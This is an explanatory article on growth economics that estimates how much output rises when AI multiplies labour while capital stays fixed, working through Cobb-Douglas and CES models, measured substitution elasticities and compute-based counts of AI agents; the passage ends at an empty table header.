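# How Much Extra AI Labour Raises Output When Capital, Land and Institutions Are Fixed

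## What does it mean to add AI labour to a growth model?

A growth model is a small set of equations that relates a country's total output, or GDP, to the inputs that produce it: workers, machines, buildings, land and the state of technology. AI labour is the work that AI systems do, measured by the number of human workers needed to do the same amount. Economists add it to human labour in these models to estimate how much output would rise.

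If AI multiplies an economy's labour by x, by what factor does output rise? The answer depends heavily on what the additional workers have to work with. An input such as capital, land or a legal system is a complementary factor if it makes labour more productive and labour cannot fully replace it. It is also a fixed factor if its quantity does not change when labour is added over the period under study.

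### Production functions and diminishing returns

A production function gives the output that a firm or a whole economy can produce from any combination of inputs. With two inputs, capital K (machines, buildings, computers) and labour L, economists write it as Y = F(K, L), where Y is output. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) give the function two properties that most growth models share. The first is constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. They reason that "doubling the earth", with all its workers and machines, would presumably double what it produces. The second is diminishing returns to each input, meaning that if capital stays fixed, each extra unit of labour adds less output than the one before.

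A small office has both properties. Suppose ten clerks sit at ten desks and each settles 10 insurance claims a day, for a total of 100. The firm hires ten more equally able clerks but buys no desks. The eleventh clerk uses whichever desk is free over lunch, makes phone calls from the corridor the rest of the day, and adds 6 claims. Each further clerk finds fewer free desks and adds a little less, down to 2 claims for the twentieth. Together the newcomers add about 40 claims, so twice the labour yields 1.4 times the output. With ten more desks and the floor space for them, the firm would have settled 200 claims, so the whole shortfall is due to the missing desks.

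The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. In this example, the marginal product is 6 claims for the eleventh clerk and 2 for the twentieth. The output elasticity of labour is the percentage rise in output from a one percent rise in labour, with all other inputs held constant. The eleventh clerk adds 10 percent to labour and 6 percent to output, so the elasticity is 0.6. By the twentieth clerk, it is below 0.3.

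Economists have long applied this reasoning to whole countries, with land in place of desks. According to Jones (2016), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, nearly all models of the transition from stagnation to modern growth include a fixed supply of land, so a larger population lowers the marginal product of labour and living standards. Jones acknowledges in a footnote that history also supports the opposite assumption, since until very recently people who needed more land spread out and found it. Whether a factor is fixed is therefore an empirical question about a particular place and period.

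Jones also warns that a single function can describe a whole economy only under very strict conditions, and that nobody believes these conditions hold. Economists still use one as a simple way to interpret data from a far more complicated world.

### Why the labour share serves as an estimate

Nobody can double a country's workforce overnight to measure the elasticity, so economists infer it from income statistics. The inference has two steps. In a competitive market a firm goes on hiring as long as the next worker adds more than the wage, and if it pays its workers less than their marginal product, another firm will offer them more. The wage w therefore settles at labour's marginal product, ∂Y/∂L. Multiply both by L/Y, the number of workers per unit of output:

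wL/Y = (∂Y/∂L) · (L/Y)

The left side is the labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers, and the right side is the output elasticity of labour. In the office with ten clerks, each clerk earns a wage worth 6 claims a day, so the clerks receive 60 of the 100 claims and the owners of the desks receive the other 40. The labour share is therefore 0.6, which is also the elasticity.

Payments at marginal product add up exactly to total output only when returns to scale are constant. Hanson's 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* assumes that doubling all the listed inputs less than doubles output, so some income is left over after every input has received its marginal product. If workers receive part of that remainder, the labour share overstates the elasticity of output with respect to labour.

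Modellers commonly set the US labour share at about 0.6, as *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) does. The official series for US business is now lower, at 52.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026, which GDN Online reported was the lowest since the series began in 1947. Indeed Hiring Lab puts the share in the early 1950s at 65 percent. A lower labour share need not mean an equally low elasticity of output with respect to labour. A firm with enough market power to price 10 percent above its marginal cost pays workers about 9 percent less than the value of what they add, and in an economy of such firms a labour share of 0.53 would correspond to an elasticity of 0.58. The usual 0.6 is a reasonable round number with an uncertainty of several percentage points.

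The more serious limitation is that the estimate is local. Wages reflect what one more worker would add to today's mix of labour and capital, and they don't directly measure what the billionth AI worker would add. A manager who applied the eleventh clerk's 0.6 to all ten new hires would have expected 160 claims a day but got 140.

### The elasticity of substitution

Labour's output elasticity changes as labour multiplies, at a rate that depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. In the definition Trammell and Korinek use, if the price of one input falls by 1 percent relative to another, buyers who want the most output for their money raise the quantity they buy of the first input relative to the second by σ percent. At σ = 0 the proportions never change. For example, a bicycle maker needs two wheels per frame whatever wheels cost. As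 σ grows towards infinity, buyers move towards buying only the cheaper input.

When σ = 1, a 1 percent fall in an input's relative price leads to a 1 percent rise in its relative quantity, and each input's share of total spending stays the same. When σ is below one, the inputs are complements, and an input that becomes abundant gets a smaller share of spending. Trammell and Korinek give the example of food, which took up more of people's income when it was scarce. When σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and the abundant input's share rises.

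Growth models mostly use two formulas. The Cobb-Douglas production function takes its name from the mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas, who in 1928 used it to model American growth between 1899 and 1922:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

The Cobb-Douglas production function has an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. Labour's exponent, 1−α, is its output elasticity and, under competitive pricing, also the labour share, and it stays the same however much labour the economy has. Cobb-Douglas is therefore the one case in which today's labour share remains a correct guide to how much very large additions of labour raise output.

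The CES production function (for constant elasticity of substitution) allows any value of σ:

Y = A · [a · K^ρ + (1−a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here a is a weight between zero and one, and ρ is negative when σ is below one. As σ approaches one, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. In the CES case, labour's output elasticity is (1−a) · (AL/Y)^ρ. When labour grows and capital does not, output grows more slowly than labour, so L/Y rises. If ρ is negative, the elasticity then falls, as it did in the office example, and output approaches a ceiling. If ρ is positive, the elasticity rises.

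Economists had an empirical reason to move from the first formula to the second. Labour shares in advanced economies have declined since the 1980s. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) explains that Cobb-Douglas rules out such a decline because its exponents fix the shares. The decline alone does not show whether σ is above or below one.

### Productivity, levels and growth rates

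The letter A in both formulas is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the measured quantities of inputs do not explain. Economists calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from the growth of output. Jones recalls an old name for this remainder, the "measure of our ignorance". It includes the effects of better technology, better management, better laws and the movement of workers and machines to firms that use them well. American output per hour grew by 2.5 percent a year between 1948 and 2013, and Jones attributes 2.0 points of that to TFP, including the growth in capital that higher productivity brought about.

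A rise in TFP or in labour can change output in two ways that are easily confused in forecasts. A level effect is a one-time rise, in which output climbs to a higher path and then grows at its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate itself. If an economy growing by 2 percent a year receives a level effect of 50 percent spread over a decade, it grows by about 6.2 percent a year for ten years and by 2 percent after that. If instead its growth rate rose permanently from 2 to 3 percent, it would need about 42 years to get 50 percent ahead of its old path, but the gap would keep widening. A decade of fast growth is therefore weak evidence of a growth effect. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) describes the same pattern for rising research effort and schooling, which in a standard model raise growth temporarily and the level of income permanently.

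Multiplying labour by x once raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. If AI labour continues to multiply, it can keep growth higher for as long as the expansion lasts and the other inputs do not prevent it. Research done by AI may add to either effect by raising A.

### AI as additional workers

The most direct way to include AI labour in a growth model is to add it to human labour. Hanson's paper uses the formula L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace a person. Ordinary computers are a separate input that makes workers more productive. If an economy has 100 million workers and gains AI systems equal to 900 million more, total labour rises by a factor of x = 10. With capital K fixed, output then rises by a factor of F(K, 10H) / F(K, H).

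Adding AI workers to human workers treats them as perfect substitutes, which requires an exchange rate between them. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), one unit of AI capital does the work of φ units of human labour, so the sum becomes H + φa, where a is the quantity of AI capital. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, lets the rate differ between kinds of work. Each kind requires its own amount of computing power, and that amount is infinite for work that no computer can yet do. An economy can then have ten times as much bookkeeping but no more nursing than before, so a single x no longer describes its labour supply. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI likewise adds to only one of three classes of labour. The second class works alongside AI and cannot be replaced by it, and the third builds the AI.

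AI workers also run on equipment, which complicates the phrase "capital is fixed". The revised edition of the survey by Trammell and Korinek (2023) has a version in which a single capital stock K serves both purposes:

Y = A · (zK)^α · (L + θ(1−z)K)^(1−α)

A share z of the capital is ordinary equipment and the rest is robots, each unit of which makes θ robot workers. Robots are worth building only when equipment is plentiful enough relative to workers, which happens when K/L exceeds α / ((1−α)θ). Each additional robot in this version leaves less equipment for the other workers. The simpler experiment raises labour tenfold and holds K fixed, with chips and data centres excluded from K. Hanson instead lets investors produce every kind of capital instantly, and growth in his numerical example jumps from 4.3 to 45 percent a year. All these cases use the formula L = H + U, and their results differ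 because they make different assumptions about the other inputs.

### AI as capital that takes over tasks

Other models divide production into tasks and let AI, as a form of capital, take over some of them, so they have no AI workers to count. In Korinek and colleagues' model, a task such as reviewing contracts consists of many separate instances, and firms assign each instance to labour or capital, whichever is cheaper. Labour and capital are perfect substitutes within an instance. Across instances, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, so a cheap contract review is a poor replacement for a missing site visit. Progress in AI makes capital the cheaper choice for more instances, and it can also make workers more productive on the instances they keep.

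This approach uses the share of work that AI performs and the cost saving on each piece of that work, instead of the size of x. In the middle scenario for 2030, AI affects 30 percent of tasks, weighted by wages, and firms use it for 40 percent of the instances of those tasks. AI therefore performs 12 percent of the work, at a unit cost about 36 percent lower than before (a fall of 0.45 in logarithms).

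### AI as a rise in TFP

The shortest route is to leave K and L alone and raise A. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, include faster productivity growth directly in their long-term scenarios. Modellers who want to derive the increase often use Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978 by which the gain in TFP is approximately the sum of all cost savings, each weighted by its share of spending. For the scenario above, Korinek and colleagues multiply the labour share by the three figures for AI:

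0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

TFP rises by about 3 percent. This is close to the exact solution of their model, 0.029, though they caution that the shortcut may not be accurate enough for much larger changes. The shortcut also estimates only TFP, not total output. GDP in the same scenario rises by 8.3 percent, mostly because firms respond to AI by installing more capital.

Official statistics also leave AI's contribution in the total factor productivity (TFP) residual by default. Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025) object to this in *Evolving the Productivity Equation* and propose counting "digital labor" as a separate input.

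Under Cobb-Douglas, the choice between more workers and higher TFP makes no difference to output, since multiplying L by x has the same effect as multiplying A by x^(1−α). In the CES formula with σ below one, the choice matters because A multiplies the whole bracket, while L is inside it with capital. If capital stays fixed, a tenfold increase in A raises output tenfold, but a tenfold increase in L raises it by much less. A modeller who treats AI as a rise in TFP therefore assumes that a shortage of capital will not limit the gain.

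## How much does output rise if capital is fixed and the model is Cobb-Douglas?

With capital fixed, the Cobb-Douglas function gives the output gain from extra labour in two lines. Before AI labour arrives, output is

Y₀ = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

If AI labour multiplies total labour by x while A and K stay as they were, output becomes

Y₁ = A · K^α · (xL)^(1−α) = x^(1−α) · Y₀

Output therefore rises by a factor of x^(1−α), where 1−α is the labour share. The size of the capital stock and the level of technology cancel out. How the other inputs are divided among machines, buildings and land also makes no difference, as long as all of them stay fixed.

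| Labour multiplied by | Output factor, share 0.5 | Output factor, share 0.6 | Output factor, share 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.52 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.98 | 5.01 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 15.8 | 25.1 |

By this rule, at a share of 0.6, the insurance office with twenty clerks and ten desks would have settled 152 claims a day instead of 140.

Multiplying output by m requires multiplying labour by m^(1/(1−α)). With a labour share (1−α) of 0.6, doubling output takes 3.2 times as much labour, and a tenfold increase takes 46 times as much. The tenfold increase would take 100 times as much labour at a share of 0.5 and 27 times as much at 0.7.

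### Why the marginal product falls but output has no ceiling

The marginal product of labour in this model is (1−α) · A · (K/L)^α, so multiplying labour by x multiplies the marginal product by x^(−α). With a labour share of 0.6, α is 0.4, and the marginal product falls to 76 percent of its starting value when labour doubles, to 40 percent at ten times the labour and to 16 percent at a hundred times. If one more worker originally added $100,000 a year, one more adds about $40,000 after labour has grown tenfold. Average output per worker falls in the same proportion, since ten times the workers produce about four times the output.

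Even so, output keeps rising, because the number of workers grows faster than the contribution of each one shrinks. Increasing the workforce tenfold adds 3 times the original output. Going from ten times the original workforce to a hundred times adds another 12 times the original output, and going on to a thousand times adds another 47. Output would have a ceiling only if the marginal product fell faster than 1/x, and under Cobb-Douglas it always falls more slowly.

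The formula assumes that firms can always produce more with the same equipment by adding labour. For example, they can run a factory for three shifts instead of one, service the machines more often, and plan deliveries so that no truck drives half empty. With a hundred times the labour, each worker has 1 percent as much equipment as today and still produces 16 percent as much. No economy has ever multiplied its labour a hundredfold with its capital unchanged, so the factor of 15.8 is an extrapolation from much smaller changes and is less reliable than the factor of 1.52 for a doubling.

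### Which labour share to use

Estimates of the labour share differ partly because statisticians define income differently. GDP is a gross measure, so it includes the output used to replace worn-out machines and buildings. Replacement takes about 16 percent of US GDP, so labour income equal to 0.6 of gross output is 0.714 of net output.

Applying the gross share to gross output and then subtracting depreciation gives a better estimate of the gain in net income than using 0.714 as the exponent, which overstates it. Depreciation depends mainly on how much capital there is, and here capital is fixed. If gross output rises from 100 to 398 and depreciation stays at 16, net output rises from 84 to 382, a factor of 4.5. An exponent of 0.714 would give 5.2.

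Self-employment income is also hard to divide between labour and capital. A plumber's income is partly a wage and partly a return on a van and tools, and the national accounts don't separate the two. Suppose that employees receive 53 percent of national income, the self-employed 10 percent and the owners of companies 37 percent. The labour share is 0.53 if all self-employment income counts as profit and 0.63 if all of it counts as wages. Splitting it between wages and profit in the same proportion as the rest of national income gives 0.59. In a country where most people farm or trade on their own account, the choice of method can change the estimate by tens of percentage points.

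The International Labour Organization puts the global labour share at a little over half, including an allowance for the labour of the self-employed. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) add AI and human workers together in a Cobb-Douglas function and give labour an exponent of 0.7, though they let capital grow through investment. For US GDP with capital fixed, a labour exponent of 0.6 is a sensible central value, and 0.5 to 0.7 covers most reasonable alternatives.

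The choice of labour share matters more as x grows. Moving from a share of 0.6 to 0.7 multiplies the predicted output by x^0.1, which is 1.07 when labour doubles, 1.26 when it rises tenfold and 1.58 when it rises a hundredfold. The gap between the two predictions therefore widens by 7 percent with each doubling of labour. The choice makes little difference to a forecast that AI will double the workforce, but if the workforce grows a hundredfold, output rises 16-fold with a share of 0.6 and 25-fold with a share of 0.7.

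### How many AI agents the chips could run

x depends first on how many AI systems the world's chips can run at once. *Counting AGIs* quotes an early guess that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, each producing ten words per second. Recent estimates for the whole industry are in the tens of millions or higher.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power and its uses, calculates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) what the chips installed by the end of 2025 could do. The calculation covers Nvidia's newest generation of chips, about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, and assumes that they all run Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights. Epoch AI checked its theoretical model of the hardware against 111 measured runs.

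The chips could produce 20 billion tokens (word fragments) per second for short requests but only 500 million for the longest ones, because agents working on long documents or large programs must keep far more text in memory. Epoch AI assumed that each user needs at least 35 tokens per second. At that speed, the chips could run about 14 million simultaneous sessions with the longest requests, or about 170 million in the middle case, where each request has about a fifth as much text as the longest ones.

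Planned chips would support more agents. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers expect to ship from 2025 through 2027, because this memory limits how many AI chips anyone can build. They convert the memory into a number of chips and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run, counting one continuously running session of a leading model, such as those behind today's coding assistants, as an agent. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives their result as 33 to 171 million agents at once. The same hardware could support about 1.9 billion agents if it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper and more efficient model. Delays in building data centres could mean it takes longer to reach these numbers.

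The capacity is growing quickly, at a rate that depends on what one measures:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Total computing capacity, latest year | 2.6-fold |
| Capacity to serve a fixed model, as modelled in May 2026 | 3.4-fold |
| Capacity to run agents, latest year | 4.6-fold |

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) gives the figure for chip sales, and *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) gives the comparison between agents and total computing capacity. Running agents depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as raw arithmetic, so counting only arithmetic operations misses part of the improvement.

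These rates don't include gains from better software. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* cites Korinek and McKelvey's estimates that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while the quality-adjusted output of AI systems grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. The number of agents of any fixed ability can therefore grow much faster than the number of chips.

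### Why an agent is not a worker-equivalent

An agent can run for all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so one agent can work as many hours as 4.2 employees. Li and Bye use this ratio to convert their agent count into the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time staff. They point out that the comparison leaves out the speed and quality of the work. It also assumes that the agent always has something to do, but an agent that finishes a contract at 2 a.m. may have to wait until 9 a.m. for someone to approve it.

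How fast AI agents work compared with people varies greatly by task. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a March blog analysis by 01.me, estimates that 6.8 million agents could produce as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people. For work that involves clicking through desktop software, it puts agents level with people or behind them. The best agent at that time completed 72.7 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, against 72.4 percent for humans, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. Models have improved since March, but the difference between kinds of work is still a reason to distrust any single figure for how many people an agent can match.

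The share of jobs that an agent can complete at all also matters. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated about 7 million digital workers, but warned against reading this as 7 million jobs, because people can do many tasks that AI systems cannot do with any amount of computing power. The count also depends on the method. Equating a worker with the computation that a human brain might perform, 10^15 operations per second, would have given only about 100,000 workers.

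### A worked conversion

The calculation below converts Li and Bye's agent count into a value of x for the United States once all the chips shipped through 2027 are running. Some inputs are estimates and others are assumptions.

| Step | Multiply by | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once, near the middle of the range | – | 100 million |
| Share working for the US economy | 0.72 | 72 million |
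| Share of capacity doing paid work | 0.20 | 14.4 million |
| Hours per week, 168 against 40 | 4.2 | 60.5 million |
| Share of work completed to a usable standard | 0.5 | 30 million |

The 72 percent is the share of AI computing power that has ended up in the US since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Using it assumes that chips in the US work only for US firms. The 20 percent is Li and Bye's conservative assumption about how much computing serves paying customers, with the rest going to uses such as training and research. The calculation also assumes that the completion rate is one half and that failed work is worth nothing and takes no time to check. Finally, it assumes that agents work at human speed, always have a task waiting, and can do any job in the economy as well as the average worker.

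Erdil and Besiroglu put the US labour force at 165 million. If all of them work full time, x is (165 + 30)/165, or 1.18. At a labour share of 0.6, output rises by a factor of 1.18^0.6 = 1.11, or 11 percent. A share of 0.5 would give 9 percent and a share of 0.7 about 12 percent, so at this scale the labour share matters far less than the other assumptions. Each row after the first in the table below changes only one of those other assumptions.

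| Assumption changed | AI labour, in millions of workers | x | Output gain at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1.18 | 11% |
| 33 million agents | 10 | 1.06 | 4% |
| 171 million agents | 52 | 1.31 | 18% |
| All capacity does paid work | 151 | 1.92 | 48% |
| Agents work ten times as fast as people | 302 | 2.83 | 87% |
| 1.9 billion agents on a cheaper model, equally capable | 575 | 4.48 | 146% |

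The bottom row is generous, because a cheaper model would probably complete less of the work. A rough estimate for the present starts with the 14 million long sessions that the newest chips could run at the end of 2025. If that number grows 3.4-fold in a year, it will reach about 49 million by the end of 2026. By the same conversion, that is equivalent to 15 million workers and raises potential output by 5 percent. The gain won't appear in GDP if firms have not yet found work for the agents.

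Demand may be the tighter limit for a while. Li and Bye calculate that selling 20 percent of the planned capacity at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if AI developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold annually, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If customers spent only $1 trillion at current prices, they would use between a fifth and two fifths of the AI labour in the main case, and output would rise by 2 to 4 percent. If prices fell, the same money would buy more agents, and firms would add agents only while each one produced more than it cost to run. Epoch AI's May analysis suggests that demand may not be the tighter limit, because token use is growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold.

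The answer also depends on the choice of country. Without the 72 percent adjustment, the same agents equal 42 million workers, which raises x by only about 1 percent if the labour force is the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. That understates their contribution, because the average worker worldwide produces far less than the average American. Worker-equivalents therefore have to be defined in terms of a specific kind of worker, and the labour force in the denominator has to be measured in the same terms.

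A tenfold increase in US labour would take about 1.5 billion worker-equivalents from AI, far more than any of these cases assumes. If AI labour grew from the main case's 30 million at the end of 2027 and everything else stayed the same, it would reach 1.5 billion in mid-2030 at 4.6-fold growth a year, or in early 2032 at 2.6-fold. Output would then be four times as high as without AI, provided that agents could do every kind of work and that workers with a tenth as much equipment each were still 40 percent as productive as before.

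## What if labour and capital substitute less easily, or more easily?

The Cobb-Douglas result that ten times the labour yields about four times the output depends on an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) of exactly one. Most measurements put it below one. In that case, a fixed capital stock puts a ceiling on output, which is 2.5 times today's level if σ = 0.5.

### The ceiling on output

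To compare different values of σ, economists rescale the CES production function so that every version starts from today's output and today's income shares, a step they call normalization. With capital fixed and labour multiplied by x, the rescaled function is

Y₁/Y₀ = [π + (1−π) · x^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

where π is capital's share of income today, here 0.4. Whatever the value of σ, the first 1 percent of extra labour adds 0.6 percent to output. The versions diverge only as labour grows further.

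When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so x^ρ shrinks towards zero as x grows. The labour term then disappears from the bracket and only π remains. Since 1/ρ equals −σ/(1−σ), output approaches a maximum of

Y₁/Y₀ → π^(−σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, and the ceiling is 1/0.4 = 2.5.

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
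| 10 | 1.26 | 2.17 | 3.98 | 5.28 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 2.46 | 15.8 | 41.0 |
| Without limit | 1.26 | 2.50 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

At σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in labour achieves 78 percent of the gain that unlimited labour would bring. The insurance office is close to this case. With twice the clerks it settled 140 claims a day, and σ = 0.5 predicts 143. The most it could settle, with any number of clerks, would be 250 a day. At that point every desk would be in use day and night, colleagues would have prepared every file in advance, and another clerk would have nothing useful to do.

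The ceiling also depends on labour's share of income. At σ = 0.5, it is 2.0 if that share is 50 percent and 3.3 if it is 70 percent.

When σ is above one, adding labour can raise output without limit. At σ = 2, a tenfold increase in labour raises labour's output elasticity from 0.6 to 0.83. However, σ = 2 also implies that today's workforce could produce 36 percent of today's output without buildings, vehicles, power stations, tools or any other capital. That is hard to believe, so even if σ is above one for small changes, it is unlikely to stay there for very large ones.

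For small additions of AI labour, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (σ) hardly matters. The 30 million worker-equivalents estimated for the end of 2027 would raise US output by 11 percent under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), 10 percent at σ = 0.5 and 9 percent at σ = 0.2.

### Measured values of σ

Economists infer σ from how much firms raise capital per worker when wages rise relative to the cost of renting capital. More than a hundred studies have made some version of this calculation, and two large reviews have pooled their results.

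Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, collected 2,419 estimates from 77 US studies and analysed how the estimates vary with each study's methods. They put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87 and rejected Cobb-Douglas throughout.

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, gathered 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution from 121 studies covering many countries. The average was 0.9, close to the value of 1 that Cobb-Douglas assumes, but the least precise estimates tended to be the largest, a sign of selective publication. Researchers discard negative estimates because a negative elasticity makes no sense, but publish estimates that are too high by the same amount because the error is less obvious. Correcting for this lowers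 the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to studies that compare industries instead of countries and that use data on the cost of capital as well as wages lowers it further, to 0.3. The 0.3 is less secure than the 0.5 because it depends on a judgement about which methods are best, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.6.

Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, examined how inputs and productivity moved together in 61 US industries from 1987 to 2021 and found an elasticity of around one half. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give Young's range as 0.4 to 0.5. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, used data on individual factories to estimate an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing as a whole.

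About a fifth of the estimates of σ that Gechert and colleagues collected are above one. The best known, 1.3, comes from Karabarbounis and Neiman's 2014 study of the worldwide fall in the labour share. They attributed the fall to cheaper investment goods, which led firms to use more capital. This explanation requires σ above one, because below one a more abundant input receives a smaller share of income. Thomas Piketty's account of rising capital shares also requires σ above one. Other economists explain the falling labour share by automation, offshoring or the growing market power of large firms, none of which requires a high σ.

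The table applies each estimate to an economy with fixed capital and a labour share of 0.6.

| Estimate | σ | Output with ten times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues, preferred methods | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Young | 0.4–0.5 | 1.8–2.2 | 1.8–2.5 |
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected average | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Oberfield and Raval | 0.5–0.7 | 2.2–3.0 | 2.5–8.5 |
| Knoblach and colleagues | 0.45–0.87 | 2.0–3.6 | 2.1–460 |
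| Karabarbounis and Neiman | 1.3 | 4.6 | none |

The ceiling on output is extremely sensitive to σ. Across Knoblach and colleagues' range, it rises from about 2 to 460, while output at ten times the labour rises only from 2.0 to 3.6. We can therefore use the measurements to make a rough forecast for a tenfold increase in labour, but not for unlimited labour. A σ of 0.5 is a reasonable central value, and it roughly halves the Cobb-Douglas prediction for ten times the labour.

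### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates differ partly because studies allow different lengths of time for adjustment. A factory designed for 200 workers cannot make good use of 2,000 next month, but its owners may eventually install equipment that suits a larger workforce. Gechert and colleagues find that explicitly short-run estimates are lower by about 0.4, which leaves a short-run elasticity close to zero. Part of the difference may reflect slow decisions by managers rather than the technical limits of the equipment. A forecast of the effects of AI labour over the first year or two should therefore use a low σ. A long-run σ is hard to reconcile with fixed capital, because it assumes years of redesign, during which the capital stock would normally grow.

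The elasticity of substitution between labour and capital can also differ between a single factory and the whole economy. If labour becomes cheaper, each factory uses somewhat more of it, and customers buy more of the goods that take a lot of labour to make. In an earlier version of *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Raval and Oberfield show that the economy-wide elasticity is a weighted average of the elasticity within factories and the elasticity of customers' demand. For example, if the first is 0.4, the second is 3 and demand has a weight of 10 percent, the economy-wide elasticity is 0.66. This is the right figure for forecasting total output, because capital can move between firms even when its total is fixed.

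The hardest problem is biased technical change, which favours one input over the other. In the data Young uses, US capital per worker grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1987 and 2021, while wages rose by 0.9 percent a year relative to the cost of capital. If technology had improved capital and labour equally, σ would be 1.7/0.9, or about 1.9. If it instead raised the productivity of labour by 2.5 percentage points a year more than that of capital, firms would have needed fewer workers per machine at any given wage, and the same growth rates would imply σ = 0.5. Economists proved in the 1970s that σ and the bias cannot both be estimated from data on prices and quantities without a further assumption.

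In a simplified version of Young's analysis that holds income shares at their averages, elasticities of 0.59 and 1.42 fit the data equally well. Only changes in the shares over time favour the value below one. Oddly, an elasticity of σ = 0.5 implies that the productivity of US capital has fallen by about 0.9 percent a year. Avoiding any decline would require σ above 1.38, which is the best argument for a high elasticity. Young's preferred explanation for the decline is automation. When machines take over more kinds of work, the same capital is spread across more tasks, so each unit appears less productive. Jones and Tonetti find a similar decline of 1 percent a year since 1950 and explain it in the same way.

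The two reviews disagree about how much this problem matters. Knoblach and colleagues attribute most of the variation between estimates to the way researchers model technology, whereas Gechert and colleagues find that such choices make little systematic difference. One review covers only the United States, but the difference in samples may not fully explain the disagreement. Both find a typical value below one.

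### No study observed a tenfold increase in labour

US capital per worker grew 1.7 percent a year over the 34 years in Young's data, or about 1.8-fold in total. Ten times the labour with the same capital would cut capital per worker by 90 percent, a change much larger than any in the data and in the opposite direction. Comparisons between rich and poor countries cover wider gaps in capital per worker, but these countries also differ in technology and institutions, and Gechert and colleagues report that such comparisons tend to overstate σ. If we use a single σ for a tenfold change, we are therefore assuming that it stays constant far outside the range in which anyone has measured it.

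Computers are a better example of an input that has multiplied many times, though they are capital rather than labour. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income paid to computers rose to 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, despite an enormous increase in computing power. A share that falls as the input becomes more abundant implies that σ is below one.

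The size of the fall in the computer share gives a less pessimistic picture. Suppose, for illustration, that computing power relative to output has grown 100-fold since 2000. With a constant σ of 0.5, the share would have fallen to about 0.04 percent. It actually fell to 3.0 percent, which corresponds to σ of about 0.93, probably because firms kept finding new work for computers. Jones and Tonetti make the related point that the elasticity between capital and labour is higher when firms can change which work they automate. If firms also find new work for AI labour, output could rise well past the ceiling that σ = 0.5 implies, though probably over decades in which capital would not stay fixed.

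### How running costs set the amount of AI labour

AI workers need chips and electricity, so firms add them until their marginal product equals their running cost. Let c be the running cost of one AI worker-equivalent as a fraction of the initial wage. Under competition, that wage equals labour's initial marginal product.

Under Cobb-Douglas, multiplying labour by x multiplies the marginal product by x^(−α). Setting this equal to c gives

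x = c^(−1/α)

If AI costs a tenth of the initial wage and α is 0.4, firms expand labour 316-fold and gross output rises 32-fold.

In the CES case, the marginal product changes by a factor of (Y₁/(x·Y₀))^(1/σ). Setting this equal to c and solving for x gives

x = [(c^(σ−1) − (1−π)) / π]^(σ/(1−σ))

With σ = 0.5 and the same running cost, x is (3.16 − 0.6)/0.4, or about 6.4, and gross output only doubles.

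Gross output overstates the gain because part of it goes to running the AI. Initial wages total 0.6 of initial output, so the running cost is 0.6 · c · (x−1) times initial output. Under Cobb-Douglas this is 18.9, which leaves 12.7 of the 31.6. At σ = 0.5 it is 0.32, which leaves 1.70 of the 2.03.

| Running cost / initial wage | σ | Labour | Gross output | Net of running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
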